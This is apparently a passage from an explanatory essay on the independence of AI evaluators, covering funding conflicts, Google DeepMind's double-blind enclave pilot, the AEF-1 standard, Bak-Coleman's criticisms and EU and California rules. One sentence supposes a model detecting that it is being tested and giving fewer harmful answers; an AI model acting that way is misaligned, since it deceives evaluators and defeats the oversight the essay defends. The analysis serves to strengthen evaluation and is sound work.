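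Paid evaluators have a reason to keep their clients happy. A client can also gain an advantage without influencing the results, as when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and received most of the answers. The contract can limit such problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a company settle their access before the review begins. Otherwise, the company could restrict access as soon as the evaluators found something worrying. The company may reasonably insist on security measures such as supervised access and activity logs, but controlling the evaluators' notes would make their findings less credible.

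Non-profits can avoid taking money from the companies they test and still depend on donations from their employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted donations. None of its revenue came from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, but Transluce had carried out none when it last updated the policy.

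Non-profits also need companies' permission to see anything confidential. METR lists five AI companies that have given it access to models and free tokens. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the October 2026 assessment, but METR had the right to say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much of the argument rests on hidden evidence.

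METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and still got access to the company's records months later. We can't tell from this whether METR would have been harsher if it had needed nothing more from Anthropic.

Government institutes don't need clients or donors, but governments also want things from AI companies. According to NIST, CAISI's part in an international network of government evaluators is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. With those aims, CAISI is not a neutral judge between American and Chinese models, and outsiders could not inspect the private software test on which DeepSeek did badly. Google DeepMind (2025) says its partnership with Britain's AISI includes access to its proprietary models and joint publications. Publishing together gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

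Governments that test models together don't have equal control either. In 2025, Singapore and the UK led the network's testing of AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models. In all three of the network's published joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models, which gave them control over much of the test setup.

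### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

To keep secret questions off a developer's servers, an evaluator would normally need a copy of the model's weights, which are valuable trade secrets.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google can't see the model's answers either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the tests.

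"Double-blind" has a different meaning in medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who gets which treatment. Here the evaluators knew whose model they were testing, so the method does nothing to prevent bias in marking.

Both the model and the prompts go into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the chip encrypts in memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give the procedure:

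1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together. Each may give the other a dummy model or dummy prompts, so that both can write compatible software.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud computer. This party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
3. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each party compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects.
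4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the code for the test.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts if a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. After both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have chosen. It then shuts down.

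The protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign the fingerprint, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. A separate, temporary key encrypts the memory and disappears when the enclave stops. The cloud company therefore can't read the data, even by inspecting the memory directly, unless it colludes with the manufacturer, someone steals the chip's secrets, or the software has a flaw.

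The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

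This went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute used the same software with already public material. They tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five items.

Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind evaluations remove the need to choose between exposing the test and exposing the model. But Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot didn't meet all of its own conditions. Some proprietary code stayed in the enclave even though no one outside Google had inspected it and no program had checked it against the approved list, because Google's engineers would otherwise have had to rewrite too much of the code that runs Gemini. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the system software to confirm that it matched the public source code, because building it requires private keys.

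The evaluators therefore still had to trust the company they were testing. Nothing suggests that Google abused that trust, but a test meant to work without it should eventually remove these exceptions. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. Even so, the authors disclose the weaknesses clearly.

The technical report gives no safety scores, so it doesn't show how Gemini did, or whether models do worse when their developers haven't seen the prompts. Evaluators could measure the latter by also testing the same model on similar prompts that its developer has had for months. The pilot also doesn't show whether the method would work for the largest models, which need many chips. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work.

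An enclave also can't show whether the developer uploaded the model it sells. An evaluator could check by sending harmless prompts to both versions and comparing the answers. Secrecy can't prevent a developer from preparing for the kind of test it expects, and Google had staff in the working group behind AILuminate.

The laboratory that compares its own chatbot with three rivals could use an enclave. The outside groups could then test all four models without showing their requests to any of the companies, and reuse the same requests next year. But all four companies would have to agree to take part.

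### AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators

The enclave protects the test but does not shield the evaluator from pressure. The standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, addresses that pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published it in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard.

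Evaluators therefore wrote the rules that readers are meant to use to judge their independence. This carries a risk similar to that of a company entering its own system in its own benchmark. These evaluators know which conflicts of interest are common in their field, but they may also find it easiest to write rules that they already meet.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company providing the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must disclose any shares that the company's competitors own in it, publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation.

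The checklist accompanying the standard includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

The conditions on access are more demanding. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any questions they like, and ideally should be able to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time for a thorough assessment and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. A company that allowed only 200 fixed questions in one afternoon would not meet these conditions.

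Evaluators must control the scope of the evaluation, its methods and how they present the results. But they aren't entitled to publish every company secret they see, so readers need to know what the company removed.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much work on the risks of AI. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He then criticised that standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

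Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is that the employment question covers only current jobs. An evaluator could have left the company last month, or have a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer no. He compares this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

He gives three examples of the gap:

- One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. METR's checklist still recorded that nobody on the evaluation was working for the company.
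- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model.
- Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. His recent job doesn't appear in that report's checklist.

None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. In the first example, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist question required. AEF-1's general rule on relevant conflicts could cover all three cases, but a general rule leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant, which is why journals ask specific questions. Asking about the past four years would be a small burden, because disclosing an old job doesn't disqualify anyone. A ban would be a much greater burden in a field where many experts have worked for a leading laboratory.

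Another gap is that the rule against financial control applies only to the company under evaluation, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

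The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone further on this point for evaluators who work inside companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, its open letter from September 2026, states that no frontier AI company, whether the one under evaluation or a competitor, should own or govern such an evaluator. The letter also rules out other significant business with these companies and any reward that depends on the findings. It is unclear whether a minority investment like Anthropic's would count as ownership.

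Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Suppose a donor owns $50 million of shares in a company and gives $1 million to a non-profit that evaluates it. If a damaging report cut the share price by 4%, the donor would lose $2 million, and the evaluator could know this without being told. Transluce's policy is to report the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees, which shows that better disclosure is practical. Transluce also refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control.

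Some donors may want AI companies to look good, but others fund evaluators because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may find an alarming report more persuasive than a reassuring one. A non-profit could therefore face pressure in both directions, and the amount of a donation alone wouldn't show which was stronger.

The hope of future access is harder to regulate. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if nobody makes a threat. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address this pressure, and Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research describing the same problem among academics who rely on industry's computers and data. Disclosure helps little because nearly every outside evaluator of unreleased models would have to disclose the same thing.

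### Remedies for testers' conflicts

Every kind of tester has some interest in the result, so it helps to use several whose interests differ. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives harmful answers to 3% of a set of requests, and a rival finds 9% on the same set. If each erred only in its own favour, the true rate would lie between the two. Both figures could still be too low if the model detects that it is being tested and gives fewer harmful answers as a result.

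Adding testers with the same interests achieves much less. Suppose each tester's bias varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the biases of any two testers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n testers' results then has a bias with a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

If each tester's bias has a standard deviation of 4 points, averaging the results of three testers with unrelated biases reduces it to 2.3 points. If the testers share donors and former employers, and their biases have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 3.7. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls on companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. This would be most useful if those organisations had different funders.

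Readers can judge a tester's interests only if the tester discloses them. A useful disclosure would cover who paid for the evaluation, what share of the tester's income comes from AI companies and their staff, and any jobs, consulting or offers in the past four years. It would also cover which versions of the model the tester could use, for how long, and what the company removed from the report.

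The agreement has to give the evaluator the right to publish unfavourable results before testing starts, when neither party knows the results. The company can keep the right to remove trade secrets, provided the evaluator may report every removal and how much it matters, as METR could. The agreement could also cover the company's next few models, which would reduce the pressure on the evaluator because a critical report wouldn't end its access.

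### What laws and codes require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The Act doesn't clearly require an outsider to do this work.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further, but it is voluntary. Its chairs describe it as a tool that providers can use to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the independent testing if a model is at least as safe as one whose risks are already known to be acceptable, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The company is the first to judge whether either exception applies. The European Commission's *Requirements for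 qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on what should count as qualified and independent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but can comply by reporting that they used none.

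Other commitments are also voluntary. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, several leading companies promised to support outside evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the members.

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If such a law let developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors would still have a reason to please them. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers, though it would need enough expertise to choose well.
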